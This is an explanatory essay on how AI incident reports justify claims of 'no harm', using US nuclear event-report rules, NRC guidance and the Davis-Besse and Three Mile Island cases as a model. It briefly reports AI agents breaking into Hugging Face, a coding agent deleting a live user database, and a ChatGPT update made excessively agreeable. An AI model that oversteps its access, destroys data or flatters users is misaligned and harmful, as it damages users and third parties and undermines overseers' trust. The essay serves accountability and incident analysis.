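# Justifying claims of no significant effect in AI incident reports, and assessing conditions outside normal operation

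## What an AI incident report is and what it claims about harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. It typically describes what the system did, when the trouble began and ended, when someone noticed, what probably caused it and what the company has changed since. It usually also states the effect, such as "no customer lost data" or "a small number of users saw wrong answers". Any statement about how much harm or added risk a failure caused, including that it caused none, is a safety-impact claim.

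The company that developed an AI system often writes the incident report. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks by operating software) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Others can write reports too. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries and sorted their reporting channels into seven kinds by who reports to whom, such as users to a company, companies or their employees to a government agency, or members of the public to an agency. Outsiders also run public collections of reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on clusters of news articles, as *A pragmatic classification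 framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains.

Developers, and the deployers who put a system to use, can collect full data on their own systems, whereas public databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) conclude in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that when reports stay inside the developer, nobody outside can analyse them or hold the developer to account. For many failures, the developer's statement of effect is therefore the only one made by anyone with access to the logs.

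### What depends on the statement of effect

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions of an incident are based on harm that has already happened, though the legal definitions differ in detail. A developer that concludes nobody was seriously harmed may therefore also have concluded that it does not have to notify the authorities.

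Withdrawing a model is another such decision. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and rolled it back three days later. According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), some expert testers had told the company before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI judged the effect of the same update twice within days and reached opposite conclusions.

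The other decisions come later and involve other people's money. Someone seeking compensation has to show a loss, which is harder when there is a report that none occurred. Insurers can use incident data to estimate risk. A regulator that receives a report may audit the company, publish the information or impose a fine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) treats investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls as parts of the incident they follow, which reflects how long a claim about harm can stay in use.

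### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Sources differ on whether an AI "incident" must involve harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), limits the word to events that directly or indirectly lead to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classifies events that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, including near misses, as hazards. Wei and Heim count both harm events and near misses as incidents, and the AI Incident Database also includes "near harm" events.

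The wide sense is more useful for judging claims of no effect. Under the narrow sense, a developer that decides nobody was harmed has by definition also decided that there was no incident, even if nobody has examined the evidence.

A *hazard* is a condition that can cause harm, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A loose stair carpet is a hazard. Tripping on it and catching the banister is a near miss, while falling and breaking a wrist is a harm event. In Wei and Heim's AI example of a near miss, a model produces a political deepfake for a user, and social media platforms remove it before it spreads.

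A *safeguard* is any person, process or technical measure that can stop a failure from causing harm. *Exposure* is the number and kind of people, requests or decisions that the failure reached. Readers confuse the two because either can explain why a failure caused no harm. A kitchen fire in an empty flat injures nobody because nobody is home. The same fire in a full flat may injure nobody because an alarm woke the family. "No injuries" is true of both fires, but a safeguard worked only in the second. A safeguard can also be missing when exposure is very large, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The 133 million figure measures exposure and doesn't show how much harm occurred, if any.

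An *actual consequence* is the harm or loss of protection that occurred, and a *potential consequence* is the harm that the same failure could have caused under conditions that can credibly arise. Suppose a pharmacist hands over the wrong tablets, and the customer notices the colour and brings them back. The actual consequence is a wasted trip, and the potential consequence is the poisoning of a customer with poor eyesight. A loss of protection is an actual consequence even if no harm follows, as when a front door fails to lock overnight but no burglar tries it.

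An *off-nominal condition* is one outside normal operation, such as a disabled safeguard, an unusual use or an unexpected group of users. An *alternative condition* is any condition, normal or off-nominal, that differs from those of the incident and under which someone reassesses the failure. For example, if a car's brakes fail at walking pace in an empty car park, a busy road is a normal alternative condition, and a busy road with a broken handbrake is an off-nominal one.

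A case from July 2026 illustrates most of these terms. According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI coding agent ran software tests and then a cleanup command that emptied the table of users in a live database, reportedly because the address the project listed for its test database pointed to the live one. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records similar complaints from several developers. The wrong address was a hazard before the agent started. If the database had refused the command for lack of permission, the refusal would have been a safeguard and the event a near miss. The deleted records were the actual consequence. To find the potential consequence, an investigator would ask what the same command would do in another setting, such as to a clinic's appointment records with no recent backup.

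### Four statements about harm

Reports on such failures often run together four statements that need quite different support:

- No harm occurred.
- The investigators found no harm.
- Any harm was below a stated size.
- Nobody investigated harm.

Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines for a week, over 100,000 conversations, and one conversation in every thousand leads to an injury, so about a hundred people are hurt. The developer's staff read 300 conversations chosen at random. Even if they would recognise every injury from the text, the chance that their sample contains none is 0.999^300, or about 74%. In about three out of four such investigations, the developer could therefore truthfully write "we found no harm" even though about a hundred people were injured.

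Those 300 clean conversations do support a statement of the third kind. If one conversation in a hundred had caused an injury, the staff would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing none. They can therefore say, with fair confidence, that injuries affected fewer than one conversation in a hundred. That rate is close to their detection limit, the smallest effect that an investigation could reliably have found. This statement sounds worse than "we found no harm" because it is consistent with up to a thousand injuries, but it is based on the same evidence and is far more informative.

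"No harm occurred" is the strongest of the four statements, and a developer can sometimes justify it. If the faulty model never left a test machine and that machine's logs are complete, there was nobody it could have harmed. The statement is much harder to justify for a product with many users, whose lives the developer does not observe. Some harms also leave little trace in any log. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives psychological and reputational harm as examples that are hard to quantify.

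The fourth statement is rarely made explicitly. A company could write "We are not aware of any harm to users" whether it had searched for a month or never looked. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template in which the person filling it in marks the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. This is better than a blank or a zero, but "unknown" still doesn't show whether anyone tried to find out.

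Even careful definitions can blur the line between harm that did not happen and harm that nobody noticed. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed that the AI Incident Database add a second category, the "issue", for alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They proposed it because the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which its editors had not entered as incidents, pending a known misidentification. A single category for both situations makes sense for editors who have to file such reports somewhere, but a statement of effect must distinguish harm that has yet to occur from harm that has yet to be detected.

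Whether a company can truthfully say it knows of no harm also depends on when it says so. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and July 13, and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. So on July 17, OpenAI could presumably have said truthfully that it knew of no harm its agents had done to Hugging Face. A company also can't rely on automated monitors alone to detect problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of failures in generative AI cloud services.

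### Why authors prefer the mildest statement

Every decision described above is easier for the developer when the report states less harm. Wei and Heim find that people and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting, and the same fears presumably affect how they word the reports they do file.

Wei and Heim recount two examples from older industries. When the United States road safety agency left it unclear which documents about defects car makers had to hand over, manufacturers answered in misleading language and denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety. One of them later issued a voluntary recall for exactly the problems the agency had identified. The second example, about data breaches, is subtler. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies did not report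 breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. The data were encrypted, but the thief could decrypt them. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A team can overstate its evidence of no harm without lying. With a deadline approaching, it might check only what is easy to check, find nothing, and write "no impact" when "no impact in the logs we searched" would have been accurate. Firms also have an incentive not to look too hard. Those that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, which makes it easier to write "we found no harm".

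Outside review can have the opposite effect. OpenAI showed a draft of one incident analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and changed it in response to the group's most important criticisms. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* welcomed the publication but argued that AI companies increasingly need external accountability on whether their evidence adequately supports their claims. That seems right, especially for claims of no effect, which few readers outside the company can check.

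### Outcome and risk

Even if the developer has done everything properly and no harm occurred, that does not establish how dangerous the failure was, because risk depends on how probable harm was and how severe it would have been. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area.

A single harmless outcome provides little information about risk. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a failure causes harm once in a hundred occurrences or once in five. The failure then occurs, and nobody is hurt. That outcome had a probability of 99% under the lower rate and 80% under the higher one, so by Bayes' rule the investigator should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 55%. That still leaves about a 45% probability that the failure is twenty times as likely to cause harm.

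Most dangerous failures can also be expected to cause no harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, as well as an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody has established the ratio for AI, and it may well differ. Other fields have long used near misses to manage risk. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the Basel II banking framework includes near-miss data in risk management, and that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would go further for AI by requiring developers to report any event that weakens a claim in their pre-deployment safety argument, regardless of the outcome.

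Harmless outcomes are evidence about how often a failure causes harm, but only under the conditions in which they occurred. If the same failure happens a thousand times and harms nobody, investigators can rule out that it does harm one time in five under those conditions. They can learn little from a thousand harmless answers to healthy adults about the effect of the same answers on someone in a mental health crisis, or when a filter is switched off.

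A developer's conclusion that a failure had no significant effect raises two questions. What evidence would justify the conclusion? Under which other conditions, normal or off-nominal, must the developer assess the failure again before anyone relies on the conclusion? Nuclear power plant operators in the United States have had to address both questions for decades in the Licensee Event Reports they send to their regulator within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. Under the regulator's guidance, they assess both the effects the event had and those it could have had under other credible conditions.

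## How United States nuclear event reports assess safety consequences

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. The valve releases steam from the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, when the pressure gets too high. Because the valve didn't close again, the reactor kept losing coolant. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the control-room staff, apparently relying on that level, improperly interfered with the emergency pumps that replace lost water. The plant was running at only 9% power, and the staff stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve. The President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island later found that the event had no serious consequences.

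A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. Unit 2 was at 97% power when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped, according to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed. The staff believed that it had, and the leak continued for more than two hours. They also cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor's core melted.

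The difference in outcome was partly due to power level. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and it produces more if it was running at higher power beforehand, so Three Mile Island had much more heat to remove than Davis-Besse. Its leak also lasted more than two hours, compared with 20 minutes at Davis-Besse. An investigator who reassessed the Davis-Besse event at full power, but still assumed that the staff would stop the leak after 20 minutes, might therefore have underestimated how serious the same failure could be.

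More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer did reassess the Davis-Besse event, warning in an internal memorandum that at full power it could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates United States plants, had investigated the event. The President's Commission concluded that both had disregarded several earlier warnings that control-room staff needed clear instructions for such events. It also found that the companies that built and ran Three Mile Island had, in important cases, failed to collect enough information about safety problems, analyse it adequately or act on it. It found a similar problem at the NRC, which held a great deal of information about how plants were running but had no systematic method of evaluating it before the accident.

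### Which events a plant must report

Licensee Event Reports (LERs) already existed in 1977. Six months after the accident, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards issued a review of the LERs from 1976 to 1978, according to a letter from the NRC (1980). At that time, each plant was required to report by its technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of its licence.

The NRC replaced those duties with a single rule, partly in response to lessons from Three Mile Island. It first published the rule, with an explanation of each paragraph, in *Licensee Event Report System* (1983), and the rule took effect on January 1, 1984. It is now section 50.73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.73). It applies to the licensee, the company that holds the plant's operating licence.

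The NRC "concentrated on the potential consequences of the event as the measure of significance" when deciding which events a licensee must report. A licensee must report any event or condition that could have prevented a safety function, such as removing heat from the core, even if nobody needed that function at the time. A worker's error that could have disabled a safety function is reportable even if a colleague catches it. Whether an event is reportable doesn't depend on the plant's power level, so running at 9% power doesn't excuse a plant from reporting.

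The Commission applied the same reasoning to releases of radioactive material in the preamble to the 1983 rule. It set a lower reporting threshold for power reactors than in its general rules because a release of that size could happen only if a licensee's controls had broken down badly, not because of the harm the release would do.

Licensees don't have to report the failure of a single component under the "could have prevented" criterion if redundant equipment in the same system was working and available. But that equipment has to be redundant in fact. In one example from the preamble, a pump fails because of improper lubrication, and its backup was lubricated the same way. If engineers would reasonably expect the backup to fail before finishing its job, the licensee must report the first failure and discuss the potential failure of the second pump, even if the backup ran well on the day.

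### The contents of a report

Paragraph (b) of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, lists six things that an LER must contain:

- a brief abstract of the main occurrences
- a narrative of what happened
- an assessment of the safety consequences and implications
- the corrective actions planned
- any previous similar events at the same plant that the licensee knows of
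- the name and telephone number of someone at the company who understands the event

The narrative, the longest part, must be clear to readers who know commercial nuclear plants but not the one in the report. Where relevant, it gives the plant's operating conditions before the event, any equipment already out of service that contributed to the event, the times of the main occurrences, the cause and effect of each failure, how each failure was discovered, and which safety systems responded. If a failure disabled a train of a safety system (one of several parallel sets of equipment that can do the same job), the licensee must estimate how long the train took to return to service after the failure was discovered.

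Readers need many of these facts to check the safety assessment. They can't judge whether an event would have been worse at full power without knowing the power level at the time, or whether a backup would have worked without knowing why the first pump failed. Licensees commenting on the draft rule argued that documents they had already sent to the NRC described what the failed components did and which redundant equipment the plant had. The NRC narrowed the request but kept the principle that a reader should generally be able to understand an event and its significance from the report alone, partly because the public might not have easy access to the other documents.

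The NRC staff's guidance on writing LERs is NUREG-1022, a series whose current edition is *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013), or Revision 3. It adds that the licensee should describe the event from the plant operators' perspective, including what they misunderstood. For Three Mile Island, that would mean describing what the control-room light led the operators to believe, as well as the position of the valve. If human performance was a root cause, the licensee should consider factors ranging from missing procedures and poor training to display design, fatigue and time pressure.

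### What the regulation requires in the safety assessment

Paragraph (b)(3) is short. The licensee must assess "the safety consequences and implications of the event", and the assessment must cover two subjects.

The first is whether other systems or components were available that could have performed the same function as those that failed. Suppose a cooling pump failed during a test. The plant lost some of its protection if a second pump was ready to run, but it may have had none if the second pump was disassembled. "No injuries" would be true in both cases, as with the two kitchen fires.

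The duty is useful only if "available" means more than "installed", so NRC guidance tells licensees to indicate whether redundant trains were operable and available. For equipment that failed, they should also report when someone last showed that it could do its job, and the basis for that conclusion, such as a successful test. This sets an upper limit on how long the plant may have been without the equipment. If a pump passed a test on March 1 and failed one on April 1, it may have been inoperable for up to 31 days, even though the licensee knew about the fault for only a few minutes.

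The second subject applies to events that happened while the reactor was shut down. The licensee must discuss whether the plant had the systems it needs to shut down and stay safely shut down, remove residual heat, control the release of radioactive material, and limit the consequences of an accident. The NRC added this requirement to the 1983 rule in a later amendment. The fact that the reactor was off is not enough to show that a failure was harmless, because the fuel still needs cooling and workers take equipment out of service for maintenance during shutdowns.

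Neither of these provisions mentions potential consequences or alternative conditions. Those come from the Commission's 1983 explanation and from the staff's guidance.

### The staff's guidance, phrase by phrase

The first instruction to licensees in Section 5.2.3 of Revision 3 is to summarise the "actual and potential safety consequences and implications" of the event. At Davis-Besse, the actual consequences included the loss of coolant and the wrong response to it, and the potential consequences included damage to the core.

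The licensee should evaluate the event thoroughly enough to assess its consequences and *safety margins* fully. A safety margin is the difference between the conditions the plant reached and those at which its protection would fail. An event can cause no damage but use up most of the margin. If a component can withstand 300 degrees and reached 290, it is true to report that it was undamaged, but the reader also needs to know that it came within ten degrees of its limit.

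The licensee should also assess the event under "reasonable and credible alternative conditions, such as a different operating mode", if it would have been more severe under those conditions. For example, if an event at low power could also have happened at full power with considerably more serious results, the licensee should assess and report the results at full power. The 1983 preamble gives the same example, using 15% and 100% power. The example clearly resembles the event at Davis-Besse, although the preamble doesn't mention it.

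"More severe" covers more than harm to people. The guidance gives the example of a plant that would have been in a condition not analysed in its final safety analysis report. In that report, the licensee shows that the plant can withstand a defined set of faults and accidents. The licensee has not shown that the plant would be safe outside the analysed conditions, which is enough reason to report the alternative even if nobody can yet describe the damage.

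The guidance names three kinds of alternative condition: normal operating conditions, potential accident conditions, and additional component failures. The licensee should consider both normal alternatives and "off-normal conditions expected to occur during the life of the plant". Off-normal conditions, such as an electrical fault that cuts the plant off from the grid, are called off-nominal in the wider literature.

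"During the life of the plant" makes this a broad test, because a fault can meet it even if it is unlikely to coincide with any particular pump failure. A fault that occurs on average once in 20 years has about an 87% probability of occurring at least once during a 40-year operating licence, so it is clearly a condition to expect. For a fault with a 1% chance each year, the probability over 40 years is about 33%, and it is much less clear whether that counts as "expected". The guidance gives no numerical threshold for this phrase or for "reasonable and credible", so the licensee has to use engineering judgment.

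In the last part of the section, the staff explain that they want only the results of the thinking that licensees already do in routine operations, such as event reviews, and do not intend "to require extraordinary studies".

This limit reflects a dispute over the rule's cost and workload that began before it took effect. The NRC received 47 letters on the draft. Five predicted a great increase in work, and one estimate was $100,000 and two person-years per plant annually. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, assumed that each LER on a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) would take 100 hours to prepare and analyse. The NRC replied that the extra work should be significantly less than that, because licensees already had to evaluate significant events internally. But it gave up a provision in the draft that would have let its staff ask a licensee for an engineering evaluation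 of an especially significant event. Under the final rule, the NRC can ask only for additional information.

I find it helpful to see how these pieces would fit together, and the following case is invented.

Suppose a backup cooling pump fails its monthly test while a plant is at 15% power, and an identical second pump works. The actual consequence is that the plant lost one of its two pumps for up to a month. To show the second pump was available, the licensee gives the date of its last successful test and explains why the cause of the first pump's failure, say the wrong grease, did not affect the second. The licensee then considers the same failure at full power, and at full power during a loss of outside electricity, when the second pump would depend on an emergency generator. If the plant could still have cooled the core in both cases, the licensee can say so and explain why. The licensee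 has to report any case in which the plant could not have cooled the core, even though only a test failed.

One weakness of section 5.2.3 is that it requires the report to include alternative conditions only if they would have made the event more severe. If an LER includes none, a reader can't tell whether the licensee considered alternatives and dismissed them or never considered them. The staff avoid this problem elsewhere by telling licensees to "so state" if no inoperable equipment contributed to the event or if they know of no previous similar events.

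### Which duties are legally binding

The guidelines in NUREG-1022 describe what the NRC staff consider an acceptable way to meet the rule, but they are not legally binding. According to a notice at the front of Revision 3, only laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders contain legally binding requirements.

The duty to assess alternative conditions has a stronger basis than most of the guidance, because the Commission wrote in the 1983 preamble that such an assessment "must be included" when the event would have been more severe under those conditions. A preamble explains a regulation and is not part of its text, but it matters when interpreting the regulation. When the staff resolved ambiguities for Revision 3, they considered the rule first, then the Commission's explanation, and then other guidance.

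| Duty | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Assess the safety consequences and implications | Regulation |
| Discuss other equipment that could have performed the failed function | Regulation |
| For events during shutdown, discuss the essential safety systems | Regulation |
| Refer to known similar events at the same plant | Regulation |
| Assess potential consequences and safety margins | 1983 preamble and staff guidance |
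| Assess reasonable and credible alternative conditions | 1983 preamble and staff guidance |
| Consider off-normal conditions expected during the plant's life | Staff guidance |
| Explain the basis for calling an event "not significant" | Staff guidance |
| Explain why degraded equipment would still have worked | Staff guidance |

A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires information that licensees give the NRC, including LERs, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. A licensee that falsely reports that a backup pump was available can therefore violate a binding rule, even though the instruction to explain the basis for such a claim is only guidance.

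### Giving the basis for a conclusion

The most direct instruction on claims of no effect is one sentence in Revision 3. A licensee that calls an event "not significant with respect to the health and safety of the public" should give its reasons. The staff do not object to the conclusion, which is often correct.

A similar instruction covers equipment that was degraded but had not failed. The licensee should describe the degradation and its effects, and give the basis for concluding that the equipment would still have done its job. It isn't enough that nothing went wrong, because the equipment may not have been needed. For example, a valve that opens slowly may never have had to open during the event. To show that it would have opened in time, an engineer needs something like its measured opening time and the longest opening time the plant can tolerate.

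The staff also want licensees to explain the dates they report. If a licensee finds a design flaw in a component years after installing it, the report should give the best estimate of when the flaw arose, the reasons for that estimate, and how long the component was in service.

Two cases in the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2024), a supplement to Revision 3, show why the basis matters. At one plant, radiological data from the first months of operation indicated that some fuel rods were leaking, and projections put the number at 6 to 12. After shutdown, inspectors found holes in about 300 rods, in 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Some of those rods may have failed after the projections were made, so the projections may have been right at the time. But a report that relied on them at the end of the operating cycle would have understated the damage by a factor of at least 25.

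In the second case, tests appeared to show four confirmed fuel leaks and 12 potential ones. After further tests, the licensee's engineers and the fuel vendor concluded that there were no additional failures and attributed the abnormal readings to radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. The event was not reportable. In both cases, a reader who knew which measurements the conclusion was based on could have judged how likely it was to change.

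The supplement also affects when the 60-day deadline starts. If a licensee can't readily tell whether a serious degradation exists, "discovery" occurs when it completes the evaluation showing that one does. This avoids reports that the licensee would later have to retract, but it also gives the licensee some control over the deadline. The supplement's only check on that control is that the evaluation should be proportionate to the problem's potential safety significance.

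### Corrections and earlier events

A licensee may not know all the consequences after 60 days. The form lets it state that a further report will follow and give an expected date, which is only a target. If the original report was incomplete or contained significant technical errors, the licensee should submit a revised one. The regulation allows the NRC to make a written demand for more information when it needs this to understand an unusually complex or significant event.

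The revised report replaces the original in the NRC's database, so it must be complete in itself. A vertical line in the margin marks what has changed. If a study was still under way at the time of the first report, the licensee needs to report the results only if they would significantly change a reader's view of the event or substantially change the planned corrective action. This saves paperwork, but when a study confirms the original conclusion that an event was harmless, readers may never learn that the conclusion is now better supported.

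Licensees must mention previous similar events, which makes it harder to treat a recurring failure as a series of unrelated ones. Events are similar if they share the same underlying concern, such as the same root cause or sequence. The staff interpret this broadly for rare events, so all fires at a plant count, and more narrowly for common ones, for which two years of history may be more than enough. If an earlier event was significant in retrospect, the licensee should explain why the corrective action at the time did not prevent the new one.

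However, the regulation covers only events at the same plant, so it would not have required Three Mile Island's owner to mention the event at Davis-Besse, which belonged to another company. Connecting events at different plants is mainly the NRC's job. In 1982 its staff screened about 4,500 LERs by hand, according to the first edition of NUREG-1022, the NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983). They were looking partly for *precursors*, events that complete part of a sequence leading to a serious accident. To find them, the staff looked for events that could have been serious if plant conditions, people's actions or the extent of the equipment failure had been slightly different. The Davis-Besse event would have qualified because of both plant conditions and people's actions. The staff also looked for patterns among individually minor events, such as repeated failures of one make of relief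 valve. The NRC also estimates the risk from some events numerically.

### How well licensees have complied

The guidance contains some evidence of where licensees fell short. The first edition's instructions for writing the narrative do not warn against unexplained claims that an event was "not significant". The staff presumably added the warning later because they had read such claims. In both editions, the staff also complain that some plants had used revised reports to describe new events, discovered months after the original and only loosely related to it. That practice would make one report harder to follow and leave the later event without its own report. The complaint is very similar in 1983 and 2013. The problem may have persisted, or the staff may have kept the old wording.

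These passages are evidence that the faults occurred, but they don't show how common the faults were or how often licensees left out an alternative condition that should have been in the report. To measure these omissions, a reviewer would have to independently reassess a sample of events, including events whose reports mention no alternatives. Counting the reports that have a paragraph headed "safety consequences" would only measure whether licensees filled in the section.

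### The rule in 2026

As of July 16, 2026, paragraph (b)(3) was still in force, and the Code of Federal Regulations listed no amendment to section 50.73 after August 2007. The 2024 supplement replaced only the guidance on degraded and unanalysed conditions and left section 5.2.3 unchanged. The staff wrote it after the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, petitioned in 2018 for changes to a different rule, 10 CFR 50.72, which covers immediate notifications.

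The NRC also requires the safety assessment in Part 53, a newer set of regulations for commercial reactors. *Licensee event report system*, 10 CFR 53.1640, repeats paragraph (b)(3) of the older rule almost word for word. Neither rule mentions alternative conditions, and Revision 3 of NUREG-1022 covers only sections 50.72 and 50.73.

Part 53 does differ on which single failures a licensee can leave unreported. Section 50.73 exempts a failure if redundant equipment *in the same system* was available, while section 53.1640 exempts it if *any* other equipment was available to perform the safety function. Some failures that would require an LER at an older plant may therefore not require one at a Part 53 plant, and the licensee would then have no duty under this rule to assess their consequences in writing.

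Both texts may change soon. In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale and to issue final rules by late November 2026.

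## How nuclear regulators measure the significance of an event that hurt no one

An LER describes an event's safety consequences mostly in words, which makes it hard to compare one event with another. NRC staff therefore take the more serious events and estimate how likely each was

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures the significance of such events in two programmes. The Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) programme dates from 1979. Its main purpose, according to an NRC (2004) memorandum, is to find and rank the events most likely to have led to severe core damage if there had been further failures. In the Significance Determination Process (SDP), staff rate *findings*, which are licensee failings identified by inspectors. The rating helps the NRC decide whether a plant needs extra oversight.

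### Event trees

Both programmes use probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways an accident could happen and estimates how likely each one is. The analyst starts with an *initiating event* that upsets the plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, and then considers in turn whether each safeguard would work. For example, if the emergency generator didn't start, the staff might be able to cool the core some other way. Each safeguard's success or failure is a branch in a diagram called an event tree, and every path through the tree ends with either a safe core or a damaged one. A second diagram, the fault tree, breaks the failure of each safeguard down into causes such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake.

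The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each taken given what has already happened on that path. If the generator fails one time in 100, and the other cooling method fails one time in 50 when the generator has already failed, both fail one time in 5,000. If the same mistake can disable both, the true figure may be far higher. Much of the argument over these calculations is about how much one failure raises the chance of another.

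To rate a past event, the analyst treats whatever failed as certain to fail, and gives whatever worked roughly its usual chance of failing, because it might not have worked.

### The two measures

For an initiating event, staff calculate the *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP), which is the probability of core damage given that the event occurred. If equipment was unavailable but nothing else went wrong, they calculate the *increase in core damage probability* (ΔCDP) over the time it was unavailable.

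Here is an invented example of the increase. A plant normally has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year. With a certain pump out of service, the frequency is 6 in 100,000 per year, and the pump is out for 30 days:

(6 − 2) / 100,000 × 30/365 ≈ 3.3 in a million

The length of the outage matters as much as the importance of the pump. If the pump had been out for nine days, the answer would have been just under one in a million. This is one reason an LER needs to record when the equipment last passed a test.

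The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a page the agency last reviewed in July 2025, gives the thresholds for both programmes:

| CCDP or ΔCDP | SDP colour | ASP category |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Green (very low significance) | Not a precursor |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 | White (low to moderate) | Precursor |
| From 1 in 100,000 | Yellow (substantial) | Precursor |
| From 1 in 10,000 | Red (high) | Important precursor |
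| From 1 in 1,000 | Red (high) | Significant precursor |

The invented outage would be a precursor, and White if it resulted from a failing by the licensee. The nine-day version would be Green.

To count as a precursor, an initiating event must also be at least as risky as a benchmark event at the same plant, in which the plant loses its normal feedwater supply and its condenser and the staff cannot restore them. The NRC uses this higher threshold to screen out routine reactor trips. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused a trip with a CCDP of 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor, although a pump outage with the same number would have been.

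The NRC is legally required to tell Congress about results at the top of the scale. Under its *Abnormal Occurrence Reporting* (2025), these include any reactor event with a probability of at least one in 1,000 and any Red finding.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In February 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found cracks in several nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had corroded the lid around one of them. Over about 16.5 square inches, the steel was gone and only a thin stainless lining held back the coolant. The licensee concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

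Later that year, with the fuel out of the reactor, the licensee found two more problems. Loose paint and other debris could have blocked the emergency sump, which collects spilled water after a leak so that pumps can recirculate it. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure emergency pumps. The lid never gave way, so the plant never needed the sump or those pumps for a leak, and it released no radioactive material.

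The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the increase in core damage probability at 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. Most of that increase comes from one sequence of failures. The staff estimated a 3% chance that the damaged lid would cause a large leak during the year, compared with 5 in a million for a sound lid. They estimated a 20% chance that the sump would fail after such a leak, and an 80% chance that operators would then be unable to recover it. Multiplying the 3%, 20% and 80% gives 4.8 in 1,000.

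The staff also treated the lid's condition as uncertain. They asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it could have grown, then simulated many possible histories. In some of these, the lid failed before anyone inspected it. An analyst who considered only the cavity that inspectors found would have known that the lining had held, and might have concluded that the risk was zero.

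The SDP results for the same plant were different because staff usually rate faults one at a time under that process. They rated the lid Red, the sump Yellow and the pumps White. A blocked sump adds little risk if large leaks are very rare, and a large leak is less dangerous if the sump works. Davis-Besse had the lid and sump faults at once, so the combined ASP figure was much higher than the separate ones. In 2004, the NRC counted 18 significant precursors since 1979, and only four, including the Three Mile Island accident, had higher estimates than Davis-Besse.

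### Nine Mile Point Unit 1, 2013

On April 16, 2013, Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in New York was a day into a refueling shutdown. One pump was cooling the fuel. Workers had disconnected two spare pumps and, for a test, disabled the automatic start of the emergency pumps. A contractor then opened the wrong electrical cabinet and cut the power to some control circuits. On the operators' third attempt to restore power, a pending trip signal reached the cooling pump and stopped it. They connected the spare pumps and restored cooling after 31 minutes.

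The NRC's *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* (2013), a letter to the plant's owner, says that the event had "no actual safety consequence" because the operators restored cooling with enough margin before the water would have boiled. But the water had warmed by 27°F, which was 29% of the 94°F margin to boiling, and NRC procedure requires a numerical analysis when an event uses more than 20% of that margin.

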